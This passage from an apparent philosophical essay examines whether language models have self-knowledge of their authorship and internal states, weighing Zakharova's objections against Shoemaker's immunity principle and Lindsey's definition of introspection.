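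Zakharova concedes that a subject existing only for a single step of computation could conceivably introspect. This would help it answer "What are you thinking about now?" but would help much less with "Did you write that?", because many earlier subjects would have produced the message. For authorship, it seems better to define "I" as the current model in the current conversation, as Wang and colleagues do. There is then a fact about who wrote the text, whether or not the model has a lasting self. The objection still counts against calling a correct answer self-knowledge in the human sense.

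Zakharova's other objection is that a model that estimates its temperature from a piece of text could mistake another model's temperature for its own, because the text could have come from another model. By contrast, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a person who feels hungry may be wrong about what she feels, but cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?"

This protection is only against mistaking someone else's state for one's own. Zakharova notes that patients who disown their own thoughts make the opposite error, which is compatible with the protection. Gemini's claim to another model's programming work is therefore the relevant kind of mistake, while Claude Opus 4.6's denial of its own work is not.

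But people can be wrong about whether they produced something. Typists took credit for words that the computer had corrected, and patients with delusions of control often claimed an experimenter's hand as their own. A person can sensibly ask, "Someone typed this word, but was it me?" The objection therefore applies when comparing a person's hunger with a model's temperature, but not when comparing a typist's judgment about who typed a word with a model's judgment about who wrote a message.

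Information that only a model can access may still be about someone else. This limits another possible reply to Zakharova, that the example depends on public text, whereas a model that reads its stored activations uses information others cannot see. Lindsey's definition of introspection reflects this distinction by excluding anything a model could infer from its own output. But a model's activations also represent the user and any characters in the conversation, and Lindsey leaves open how far models tie particular states to the assistant. When G. and Lindsey put Llama-3.1-70B's own writing in the user's turn, the model's entropy was still lower than for other models' writing there, so the text was familiar to the model even though the transcript attributed it to somebody else.
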